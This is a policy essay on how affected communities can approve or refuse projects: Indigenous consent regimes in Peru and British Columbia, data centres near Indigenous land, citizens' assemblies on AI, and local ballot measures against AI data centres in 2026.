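Peru's law lets the state proceed without Indigenous consent, so the state did not need to engineer it. In June 2009 more than 30 people died near Bagua, in the Amazon, when police moved against Indigenous protesters who opposed decrees that made their land easier to develop. Two years later Peru passed a law on prior consultation, based on ILO Convention 169.

The law requires the state to inform the affected people, give them time to discuss the plan among themselves, and then negotiate. If the two sides agree, the agreement binds both. If they don't, the state decides, but it must still protect the people's collective rights. A community can therefore win enforceable promises, but only about a project it is willing to accept or cannot prevent.

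Officials also limited whom they consulted and when. In 2013 President Ollanta Humala suggested that most villages in the Andes were farming communities, not Indigenous ones, which would have excluded much of Peru's mining country from consultation. The government held its first consultation about a mining project only in 2015, four years after the law. It also tended to consult on mining projects just before issuing the last permit. By then the company already had its concession and an approved environmental study, so villagers could hardly ask for a different site.

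In 2015 the government held talks with communities about Lot 192, an oilfield in the northern Amazon with a long history of spills. It reached agreement with some of them, ended the talks without agreement from the others, and awarded a two-year contract to a new operator. Protesters then occupied oil wells and an airfield, and officials made further promises. The law had made the government negotiate, but the communities that held out seem to have gained more by stopping production than by attending the consultation.

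### British Columbia's consent agreements

British Columbia tried something closer to a veto. In 2019 the Canadian province passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA), which commits it to bring its laws into line with UNDRIP. According to Global News, then Premier David Eby told reporters that the province had done this for 20 laws by April 2026, including ones that had prevented First Nations from owning property in their own names.

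Section 7 of the act allows the province to sign an agreement with an Indigenous government under which the two make individual decisions jointly, or the province does not decide until that government has consented. Under the act, a First Nation has this power only if the province agrees to share it, one project or group of projects at a time.

British Columbia made its first consent agreement in 2022 with the Tahltan, whose territory is in the north-west of the province. It covered Eskay Creek, an old gold and silver mine that the company Skeena wanted to reopen. The Tahltan carried out their own assessment alongside the provincial one. On 11 January 2026 their government consented, subject to 38 legally binding conditions, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' analysis, *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026). The province then approved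 the mine in its first consent-based decision with a First Nation, as Follett Hosgood (2026) reported in *Amidst DRIPA Criticism, BC Claims a Win for Collaborative Decision-Making*.

In May 2026 the Tahltan also consented to the expansion of another mine, Red Chris. The province worked with them on twelve of its conditions, which respond to harms that the Tahltan identified in their own risk assessment. For example, the company must monitor the health of Tahltan people and consider future generations when it plans what happens to the land after the mine closes. These conditions are fairly good evidence of a constraint, because they can be traced to the Tahltan assessment. The 38 conditions at Eskay Creek are harder to judge, since the province might have imposed some of them anyway.

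On 15 July 2026 the province signed a similar agreement with Simpcw First Nation about Yellowhead, a proposed open-pit copper mine north-east of Kamloops. The mine needs both Simpcw's consent and a provincial certificate. Simpcw began its own assessment in May 2024, more than a year before the province began one, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C., Simpcw First Nation sign consent deal for proposed copper mine* (2026). Bennett Jones explains that Simpcw can also determine the final conditions of any certificate.

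The power applies only to the part of Simpcw territory marked on a map, and only to mines that both sides have listed. It does not cover permits under other provincial laws. Trekor Metals, which wants to build the mine, took part in discussions with industry but is not a party to the agreement.

By September 2026 the province had issued two certificates under such agreements, both with Tahltan consent. There had been no refusals, so it is unclear whether the province would respect a refusal. The two certificates do show that First Nations with the power to refuse do not automatically use it. The Tahltan had reasons to agree, including jobs and their small investment in Skeena.

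One people's consent did not settle the matter for others. Tribes downstream in Alaska oppose mines that the Tahltan and both Canadian governments support, according to *Modern Day Gold Rush* (Morrisseau, 2026). The tribes worry about the rivers they depend on, but the agreements give them no say.

### Backlash and repeal

Opponents were trying to repeal the act before any First Nation had consented to a mine under it. In October and November 2025, two members of the legislature introduced bills to repeal it, as Mondaq records. That August, a court had recognised the Cowichan Tribes' title to land near Vancouver, including some private property. The ruling rested on the constitution, not the act, but it made many owners anxious about Indigenous rights in general.

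In December 2025 the Court of Appeal's *Gitxaała* decision made the act enforceable in court. Eby had presented the act as a success, but after the decision he said it exposed the province to too much legal risk and had to change. On 2 April 2026 he proposed suspending parts of it for up to three years and said he would make the vote a confidence vote, according to CFJC Today's *Eby faces ‘complete opposition’ after proposing suspension of DRIPA sections* (2026).

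The plan lasted less than three weeks. Eby's party had a very small majority, and First Nations leaders urged members to reject the bill. On 13 April the government said the vote would no longer be a confidence vote. On 19 April, hours after First Nations leaders promised protests, it withdrew the bill for that session, according to a timeline by The Canadian Press (2026). The opposition Conservatives did not back the bill because they would support only full repeal, according to *BC Backs Off DRIPA Amendments* (The Tyee, 2026). Eby then put off any changes until at least October, according to *B.C.’s DRIPA drama, explained* (Waters, 2026).

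Mining executives also complained about the law, mainly about its uncertainty. Tomesco (2026), in *British Columbia mining hampered by DRIPA ‘confusion’*, described companies waiting for the law to become clearer. This uncertainty is a real drawback of the act, since investors cannot plan around a duty whose limits nobody knows. The section 7 agreements reduce it in one respect by specifying whose consent a company needs.

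Eby called an early election for 24 October 2026. *B.C.’s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue* (Waters, 2026) reports that the Conservative leader, Lorne Doerkson, named repealing DRIPA as his top priority, although polls found that voters cared most about the cost of living and health care. The Conservatives won 64 of the 93 seats on preliminary results, according to *BC’s New Premier Sets Out Aggressive Agenda Including Repeal of DRIPA* (Fraser Valley News Network, 2026). Doerkson can claim a mandate because he campaigned prominently on repeal, but the result does not show that most voters wanted to end Indigenous consent.

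In late November, Doerkson instructed ministers to prepare the repeal and a Property Rights Defence Act (MacLeod, 2026, *Doerkson’s Mandate Letters Aim to Reverse NDP’s Actions*). The attorney general, Caroline Elliott, called repeal a matter "of the highest priority" for the spring 2027 session, Fraser Valley News Network reported on 2 December. The act therefore remains in force for now. First Nations leaders complained that the new premier and ministers had not yet met their leadership council (Fraser Valley News Network, 2026, *First Nations “Lawyering Up” as Repeal of DRIPA Moves Forward*).

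Repeal would end the province's power under section 7 to make new consent agreements. The wording of the repeal bill will determine what happens to the existing ones. Eskay Creek and Red Chris already have their certificates, with the conditions attached. Simpcw is more exposed, because the legislature could remove its power before Simpcw decides about Yellowhead.

Companies may gain less from repeal than they expect. *BC Tory landslide raises mining hopes, rights fears* (Lazenby, 2026) reports that the election raised the mining industry's hopes of faster permits. But in June 2026 a provincial court found that the government had not properly consulted the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation about KSM, a large undeveloped gold mine. The government had declared the mine "substantially started", which spared it a new environmental assessment. The court sent that declaration back to the ministry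 and gave the nation 90 days to make its case (Chiang, 2026, *B.C. court finds province didn't properly consult First Nation*).

The ruling did not stop the mine, since the government may make the same decision again. If the act were repealed, courts could still make similar rulings under the constitutional duty to consult. Robert Phillips of the First Nations Summit, an organisation of First Nations in the province, expects repeal to lead to more court cases and possibly protests (Depner, 2026, *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson*). He opposes direct confrontation and wants to negotiate, but within the framework of the act.

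### Can a veto survive once it matters?

Events in British Columbia could suggest that politicians tolerate a consent law only while it does not constrain them. The act survived for six years as a framework for cooperation. Within eleven months of a court enforcing it, voters elected a government that promised to repeal it.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because no First Nation had blocked a mine under the act. The backlash was against a court ruling with uncertain effects on every provincial law, and fears about private property added to it. Eby's government still signed the Simpcw agreement in July, three months after it tried to suspend parts of the act. This suggests that a consent requirement for one mine, held by a named people, is easier to defend than a general duty that might apply to anything, though the requirement may still disappear along with the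 general law.

| Case | Who could refuse | What the decision-maker stood to gain | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niyamgiri, India | 12 village assemblies, with the final decision left to a ministry | Odisha had an interest in the mine, but the national ministry had already rejected it | No mine | Yes, the court refused to allow new votes in 2016 |
| Canatuan, Philippines | The Subanon people | The government wanted more mining | Mine built after a disputed council agreed | The mine went ahead, and an apology came later |
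| Lot 192, Peru | Nobody | Oil production and revenue | Contract awarded, with more promises after protests | The state kept the power to decide |
| Eskay Creek, British Columbia | The Tahltan government | Jobs and mining revenue | Approved with 38 conditions | The approval stands, but the act faces repeal |
| Yellowhead, British Columbia | Simpcw First Nation | Jobs and mining revenue | Undecided | Repeal may come first |

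The refusal at Niyamgiri lasted because undoing it required persuading both the Supreme Court and a national ministry, neither of which depended on the mine for money. Odisha, which wanted the mine, could not reverse the result by itself. In British Columbia, the government that wants more mining also controls the legislature, which can repeal the act like any ordinary law.

A refusal is also easier to tolerate if the company has another source. Vedanta could supply its refinery with other bauxite, so the villagers could refuse the mine without stopping aluminium production. It is hard to predict whether a veto would last if it blocked the only source of something a country badly wanted. But backlash does not always overturn vetoes. Aboriginal landowners in Australia's Northern Territory have had the power to refuse mineral exploration since 1976.

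### Data centres on or near Indigenous land

Data centres raise the same questions as mines, except that a developer usually has more choice of sites, which should make it easier to respect a refusal. But developers also want to move fast, and they often announce a site before anyone has spoken to the Indigenous people nearby.

The energy company Casa dos Ventos planned a data centre for TikTok in Caucaia, in the Brazilian state of Ceará, in an industrial zone near the port of Pecém. The state environmental agency licensed it in 2025 under a simplified procedure. Leaders of the Anacé people, who claim land in the area, said nobody had properly consulted them first. ILO Convention 169 requires Brazil to consult a people whom the project may directly affect, even if the site is outside a recognised reserve.

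The Anacé had reason to be wary. The authorities had earlier moved Anacé families from their homes to make room for the port's industrial zone, including a large oil refinery that was never built. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, cancelled it in 2015.

The developer said that its closed cooling system would use about 30,000 litres of water a day, far less than the 7.6 million litres that Google first planned to use in Uruguay. If the figure is right, the strain on the electricity supply may matter more than the water. A consultation before the licence could have let the Anacé test the figure with their own expert. Their objections drew the attention of federal prosecutors but did not stop TikTok from confirming the investment in December 2025.

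In December 2024, the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a data centre complex in northern Alberta, Canada, that would cost about C$70 billion and have up to 7.5 gigawatts of its own power. The next month Sheldon Sunshine, chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, objected in an open letter to Alberta's premier that nobody had consulted the nation, and asked for the project to stop until that happened. The nation was worried about its treaty rights and the water the complex would take from a local river.

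O'Leary's company continued to plan the project. Canadian governments often start consulting only when a company applies for a permit, and by then the company may have chosen its land and attracted investors. Consulting this late is lawful if the government can still refuse the permit, but it falls short of "prior" consent.

The Woodland Cree First Nation, also in northern Alberta, chose to become a partner in Mihta Askiy, a data centre campus planned near Peace River. Its leaders could therefore influence the project from an early stage and expect a share of the income. This is stronger evidence of agreement than a signature on a finished plan. But a First Nation that owns part of a data centre also has a financial reason to accept the project's harms, and its leaders cannot consent for a neighbouring people who share the river.

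| Project | Who was asked, and when | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok data centre, Caucaia | The Anacé say that nobody properly consulted them before the licence | Prosecutors took an interest, but the investment went ahead |
| Wonder Valley, Alberta | Sturgeon Lake said in January 2025 that nobody had consulted it before the announcement | The nation's objection became public, but planning continued |
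| Mihta Askiy, Alberta | Woodland Cree took part as a partner | The nation gained influence and a stake in the project |

None of the three peoples had a consent agreement like the one Simpcw has in British Columbia. That agreement covers only listed mines, so if a company proposed a data centre in the same area, Simpcw would have to rely on the ordinary duty to consult or negotiate a new agreement.

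### The projects that never make the news

These cases are a biased sample. Journalists and campaigners report refusals, protests and lawsuits far more than agreements, and hardly anyone reports a project that a company never proposed. Few people outside the industry could name one of the Canadian mining projects on which First Nations have signed agreements.

Suppose companies consider 100 sites on Indigenous land under a strong consent rule. They drop 60 without telling anyone, because they expect a refusal or prefer to avoid negotiations. They reach agreement on 30 with little publicity. The other ten become public disputes, and five of those projects stop. A newspaper reader would conclude that half of all projects fail. Someone with a list of the 40 formal proposals would find that one in eight failed. With the dropped sites included, the rule prevented 65 of the 100 projects.

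These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. A government that wants to know how often negotiations break down should use the 40 proposals. To estimate how much investment the rule deters, it also needs to know about the 60 sites and how many of them the companies would have dropped anyway because the land was too remote or the power too expensive.

The bias affects data centres even more than mines, because a mine has to go where the ore is. A developer that expects a First Nation to refuse can build 50 kilometres away and never apply for a permit on the nation's land. Researchers could check whether companies avoided territories with strong consent rules by comparing where they built with where power, fibre cables and land prices would have led them to build. They should also ask First Nations about informal approaches, since a chief may remember a developer who phoned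 only once.

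## Using a citizens' assembly on AI

The passengers at Victoria have no council to accept or refuse the cameras for them, as a First Nation's council might do with a data centre. Organisers can give them a temporary one by choosing members of a citizens' assembly by lottery. According to DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes these assemblies, the OECD had counted almost 600 by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to city planning. The few on AI have produced recommendations but have had much less success in getting them followed.

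### Setting up an assembly

The sponsor, usually a government, sets the question, which can rule out some answers. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". That question left no room to ask whether anyone should develop them, as Petit and Oleart point out in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026). If the police asked an assembly how to make station cameras fair, they would not learn whether people wanted cameras. They should ask whether to use the cameras at all, and on what conditions.

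Organisers then hold a lottery in two stages. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes such a lottery for an assembly that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the organisers sent a questionnaire and an invitation to each. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, weighting each person's chance of selection so that the group would come close to their targets for age, sex, education and political views. If someone dropped out, they drew a replacement in the same way.

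Without quotas, an assembly would mirror the volunteers, who differ from the wider public. In the Swiss case, 44 per cent of the people who replied had a degree, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers. The weighted draw more than corrected this, and only 37.5 per cent of the final 40 members had a degree. It did less for people on the political right, who made up 11 per cent of those who replied, 7 per cent of volunteers and 8 per cent of members. Quotas also can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as how much people already care about AI. Paying members helps to attract people who could not otherwise take the time. Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, paid members $500 each and provided childcare for its spring 2026 assembly on the county's own use of AI, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

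The choice of experts can influence the result as much as the choice of members. Belgium's 2024 panel on AI had more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, found that trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing. The organisers also changed the line-up for the last weekend because they thought the members had become too negative about AI. A sponsor can guard against this by having an independent board that includes opponents of the deployment choose the experts, and by letting members call their own witnesses. Members of the Snohomish assembly could not question the county staff who used the AI tools, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. A councillor who had wanted staff to attend thought this was a mistake, and several members agreed.

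Members usually deliberate in small groups and bring their conclusions back to the full assembly. The Swiss members identified eight groups of issues in their first weekend, cut them to five, and wrote proposals for each. They finalised the wording together on a large screen. In Snohomish, one small group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and other members argued for a limit closer to 5 per cent.

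The assembly also needs a voting threshold. Snohomish members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass. A recommendation that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department got 79 per cent, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

Before the first meeting, the sponsor should promise to answer every recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons. This promise would come close to the duty of due account under the environmental treaties. The sponsors of assemblies on AI have promised less. A Belgian official guaranteed only that the members' work would reach politicians. Snohomish councillors said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider turning them into law. The Swiss organisers offered their proposals as a "working basis" for political debate, and no authority had promised to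 reply.

### How much 40 people can tell you

Suppose 22 of 40 members, or 55 per cent, vote to allow the station cameras. If the members were a simple random sample, the usual margin of error on an even split would be 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of members. For 40 people this is about 15 points, so public support could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent, and the vote does not show that most people want the cameras.

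| Number of people | Example | Margin on an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Snohomish County | 18 points |
| 40 | French-speaking Switzerland | 15 points |
| 60 | Belgium | 13 points |
| 150 | European Commission panels | 8 points |
| 1,000 | A typical opinion poll | 3 points |

These margins are only a rough guide, because assemblies are not simple random samples. Quotas can make an assembly more accurate on questions where opinion varies with age or education, but self-selection makes it less accurate, and no formula can tell us by how much. Members also influence one another, so a persuasive speaker may sway the whole assembly, and another 40 people who heard the same evidence might reach a different conclusion.

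This hardly matters for an advisory assembly, because an idea can be good even if it comes from only 40 people, and the council can run a poll to find out how popular it is. But if the result is binding, chance could decide whether the cameras go up. Suppose 45 per cent of the public would support them after hearing the evidence. Treated as a random sample, an assembly of 40 would still have a majority in favour about one time in five, and an assembly of 150 about one time in ten.

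Requiring 80 per cent support for the cameras would make this mistake very unlikely. Even if 60 per cent of the public supported them, fewer than one in a hundred assemblies of 40 would reach the threshold. However, a high threshold favours whichever outcome is the default. If the cameras stayed unless 80 per cent of members opposed them, and 70 per cent of the public was opposed, only about one assembly in nine would remove them. Deployment should therefore require a supermajority if the harm could be severe or irreversible. If the authority can easily undo the harm, a simple majority may be enough.

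### What deliberation adds to a poll

A poll of 1,000 people would measure opinion more cheaply and precisely than a citizens' assembly. But Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of what people want from AI regulation. Many people have also not yet formed a view. In the Swiss questionnaire, 27 per cent of respondents said they did not know who should have the main responsibility for governing AI. The only more common answer was the Swiss government, at 31 per cent.

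People's views can change a good deal after they discuss a subject. In October 2023, Meta held a forum on AI chatbots with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered the same questions before and after they talked in small groups and questioned experts. Their views moved by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions, according to *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), which designed the forum with Meta, also surveyed a control group. This helps to separate the effect of the discussions from that of news at the time.

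The Swiss members were more favourable to AI at the end of the assembly than at the beginning, but this change is not necessarily an improvement. Their main lecturer was a professor from the AI centre that organised the assembly. The members may have lost some unfounded fears or picked up the lecturer's enthusiasm, and the measurements do not distinguish between these explanations.

The better argument for deliberation is that it produces conditions and compromises, and a poll can't. One Snohomish member arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether but came to see its value for translation. A software engineer who arrived enthusiastic about AI began to give more weight to its social effects. A poll would have recorded one vote against and one in favour. The assembly found rules that both could accept, such as telling residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system. An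 authority can learn more from such rules about what would make a deployment tolerable than it can from a poll result.

### Assemblies held on AI

| Where and when | Sponsor | Members | Question | Result | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four countries, October 2023 | Meta | 1,545 | What principles should guide how generative AI deals with users? | Survey results | Meta used the findings in planning but named no resulting product change |
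| Belgium, February to April 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60 | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should the EU focus on? | Nine key messages | The ministry passed them to politicians |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | 40 | Open, and members chose five issues | 20 proposals | No authority promised a reply |
| India and the United States, November 2025 | Meta and five other companies | 503 | How should AI agents be used? | Survey results | The companies named no resulting product change |
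| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | County council | 29 | How should the county government use AI? | 35 recommendations | The council recognised the assembly's work |

None of these assemblies decided on a particular deployment, and none had the power to stop one.

The Belgian panel was part of the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the foreign ministry sent 16,000 invitations. One of the members' messages was that AI should assist workers and not replace them, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). But the ministry had asked for a broad vision rather than specific measures. The EU institutions had also already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so the members could not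 influence the main law on their subject.

The Swiss proposals were more specific and included a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Any of these would impose constraints if Switzerland adopted it, but a university had convened the assembly, which had no power to adopt them.

Meta's forums are less like citizens' assemblies, because members answer surveys and do not write recommendations together. They are much larger than most assemblies, so chance affects their results less, but the company decides what to ask. Meta considers a topic suitable only if it affects a whole area of policy, "not just a single product". This rules out asking whether Meta should release a particular chatbot.

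Meta attributes only one product change to a forum, the addition of "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection. The forum was about bullying in virtual worlds and involved more than 6,000 people. It may have led to the tool, but the only evidence is Meta's own account, and the company might have added the tool anyway.

In 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for high-risk medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to give final approval. A company could turn this finding into a rule for its products, but none of the six had promised to do so.

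Snohomish County's assembly came closest to deciding on real systems, because the county already owned them. Members saw a list that included number plate cameras and software that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member wondered why they were there if the county was already using it all. The council asked members for general policy, although it could have asked whether to keep the cameras and acted on the answer.

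General policy can still affect particular systems later. The assembly recommended that humans always make the final decision, and that a new oversight board of experts, residents and county employees classify each system by risk. If the council created this board and gave it power over contracts, residents would gain a lasting influence on deployments. The council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but this does not oblige it to adopt any of the recommendations.

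The European Commission held another panel in autumn 2026. About 150 citizens made 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, with AI as one of several topics, according to the Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The panel finished on 22 November, so it is too early to look for effects.

Assemblies on AI have been proposed in other countries but not held. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in December 2025 (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, 2025). The government had not set one up by June 2026, when the committee repeated its recommendation (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Scotland, a report from a one-day event for 99 people from government, business, universities and the public asked the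 UK government, not the Scottish one, for a standing assembly (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). Neither the Irish nor the UK government is obliged to act on such a request. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly.

### Abortion in Ireland and climate in France

Citizens' assemblies on other subjects have had longer to produce results. Ireland's assembly on abortion and France's on climate are among the best known, and the two governments treated their conclusions very differently.

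From 1983 the Irish constitution gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's, which made abortion illegal in almost all cases. Only a referendum could change this clause. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens with a judge as chair, and made the clause its first topic. The government had to respond to each recommendation. If it accepted one that needed a referendum, it also had to say when it expected to hold the vote.

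The members spent five weekends on the subject. In April 2017, 64 per cent voted to allow abortion for any reason, and most of those wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee examined their recommendations and supported repealing the clause. The government then called a referendum, and in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose repeal. A law passed that December allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

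France's convention began in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. The government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030, in a socially just way. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

The members made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three of them within days, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours. The climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most routes. Macron also promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, so it never took place. The members gave the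 government 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had followed their proposals.

One of their proposals was to pause the introduction of 5G mobile networks until the government had assessed their effects on health and the climate. The government auctioned the frequencies that autumn anyway. This is a useful precedent for AI because the members asked to delay a specific technology and could not enforce the delay.

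The most important difference was who made the final decision. Irish voters had to approve or reject a specific change to the constitution, and ministers could not weaken the result afterwards. The French proposals went through ministries and parliament one at a time, so the affected industries had many chances to lobby. Macron's public promise had no legal force.

The outcomes also depended partly on the question each assembly was asked. The Irish assembly could give a fairly clear answer about one clause, whereas a government can accept 100 of 149 proposals, drop the ones that would cut emissions most, and say it has listened. Politics affected the outcomes as well. Irish opinion on abortion had been changing for years, and many politicians were glad to let someone else take it up. Many of the French proposals would have imposed immediate costs on drivers, airlines or landlords. The Irish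 government could also have declined to call a referendum, so the assembly alone did not force the change.

Voters in a referendum won't necessarily support what an assembly recommends. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected, by large margins, two constitutional amendments on the family and care that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted on the original recommendations.

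An authority could copy the Irish sequence for an AI deployment. An assembly would spend several weekends studying the station cameras and write the conditions under which they might be acceptable. The public would then vote on the cameras with those conditions attached, and the result would be legally binding. This would combine the assembly's careful thought with the authority of a public vote, although the law would still have to specify who could vote and whether to require a minimum turnout.

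### Capture, mandate and delay

Critics worry that organisers can use an assembly to endorse what they already want, which Petit and Oleart call "citizenwashing". They argue that the Belgian panel and the Commission's panel on virtual worlds built support for existing EU policy, which technology companies had helped to shape. At the virtual worlds panel, organisers played a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. In Belgium, a moderator cut off a member who raised Israel's military use of AI. The panel's final messages emphasised European competitiveness and private investment.

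The change of experts in Belgium is particularly good evidence of capture, because the organisers said they made it in response to the members' criticism of AI. Other parts of the argument depend more on interpretation. People can favour investment in AI without anyone steering them towards it. The members also did not simply endorse EU policy. They worried about deepfakes and the environmental effects of AI, which EU rules did not sufficiently address, according to the Press Club in Brussels.

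Independent control of the agenda and the choice of experts would remove much of the problem. Members should also be able to widen the question. In Snohomish, facilitators kept steering the discussion away from the environmental effects of data centres, so a few members wrote their own recommendations in their spare time, which the facilitators included as an appendix after some argument. Satisfaction surveys are a poor safeguard. The Swiss members gave the organisers and facilitators between 9.4 and 10.1 out of 11 for neutrality, but members cannot easily tell when an expert has been left out.

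Company sponsorship makes capture more likely. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* asks whether anyone would trust an oil company to fund a process on regulating its own industry. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials for the forum on AI agents for balance. Such checks protect members from slanted information, but the companies still choose whether to act on the results.

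Another objection is that nobody elected the members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, argues that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". If 40 people decided on the cameras, everyone else would have to defer to them without having heard the evidence, and could not vote them out afterwards. The usual reply is that assemblies only advise. Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the aim was not to replace legislators. This answers Lafont, but an assembly that only advises constrains nobody. A binding public vote after the assembly is a better reply, because the wider public then makes the decision.

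The mandate poses a further problem for high-risk AI, because an assembly mirrors the whole population and the people whom a deployment harms may be a tiny part of it. In the data centre example, a fair lottery that drew 40 people from the million customers and 2,000 villagers together would have only about a 1 in 13 chance of including any villagers.

The organisers should therefore draw the members from the affected public. For the data centre, this means the ten villages. For the welfare office, an independent body could draw the members from the list of claimants, under the same secrecy as a ballot. This would let claimants examine a fraud-scoring system and negotiate over it, although all claimants should vote on the result. Drawing members is harder for the station cameras, because nobody has a list of the passengers.

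Finally, a government can use an assembly to put off a decision. In July 2025 the Snohomish council chose to hold one, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, and it received the recommendations a year later. The county kept using its AI tools in the meantime. During a delay, staff get used to a system and it becomes harder to remove, so a deployer may be happy to wait for the assembly's report.

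Delay has the opposite effect if the deployment has to wait too. The authority could agree not to sign a contract or extend a pilot until it has answered the assembly, with perhaps six months for the assembly and two for the reply. For a system already in use, the authority could agree to switch it off if the reply was late. The deployer would then have a reason to want a quick reply, and the assembly's members would know the decision was still open.

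## Putting AI data centres to a local vote

In many American towns, residents who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a data centre, even if the council does not want one. The result is often legally binding, unlike the municipal vote against Google's project in Cerrillos. Between January and early November 2026, voters decided at least 47 local measures on data centres and sided against the data centres in 46 of them. Some of these votes stopped projects, but others came after a developer had its permits or took place in towns where nobody had proposed a data centre.

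### How residents get a vote

| Route | What voters decide | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Whether to adopt a law that residents have drafted | The city, and developers who need its permits |
| Referendum | Whether an ordinance the council has passed, such as a rezoning, takes effect | The council, for that ordinance only |
| Charter amendment | Whether to change the city's basic law | The council, until voters change the charter again |
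| Required voter approval | Whether a large project or tax incentive may go ahead | The council, which can no longer approve it alone |
| Advisory question | What they would like officials to do | Nobody |

American cities divide their land into zones with different permitted uses, so a company that wants to put a data centre on farmland usually needs the council to rezone the land. Residents can then petition for a referendum on the rezoning. The policy tracking firm MultiState describes a referendum as "essentially a veto by the people". An initiative, by contrast, lets residents propose their own policy. But the veto covers only one rezoning ordinance, and the council may be able to pass a slightly different one later.

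Voters can also reserve future decisions for themselves. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons (1.9 million litres) of water a day. Port Washington, Wisconsin, requires it for large tax incentives, but developers there can still build without such an incentive if they have the necessary permits.

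Residents start most of these votes. *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a lobbying firm's tracker, lists 38 measures that were on the November ballot as of September, 31 of them from citizens' petitions and seven referred by councils (Montminy, 2026). People petition where they are already angry, so 46 defeats out of 47 do not show that 98 per cent of American towns would refuse a data centre.

### The votes of 2026

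Port Washington had created a tax increment district to support a $15 billion data centre campus for OpenAI and Oracle. In such a district, the city uses growth in property tax revenue to pay for infrastructure or incentives. Residents proposed requiring voter approval for any new district worth or costing more than $10 million. The measure passed in April by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

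In June, 86 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, chose to ban data centres, according to the planning newsletter CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) describes the ban as permanent and the first in California. Voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, also opposed data centres in an advisory vote in August.

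On 3 November, voters in ten states decided another 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) labels nine of these non-binding. The other 32 proposed a local law or settled a specific council decision, so they appear to be binding.

| Type of measure, 3 November | Number | Result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved | Yes |
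| Ban on large data centres, or with exceptions | 12 | Approved | Yes |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved | Yes |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved | Yes |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Approved | Yes |
| Financial guarantees from developers who take tax incentives | 1 | Approved | Yes |
| Rezoning land or allowing data centres on it | 5 | Rejected | Yes |
| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected | Yes |
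| Extra review of large projects | 1 | Rejected | Yes |
| Question opposing data centres | 2 | Approved | No |
| Question supporting data centres | 7 | Rejected | No |

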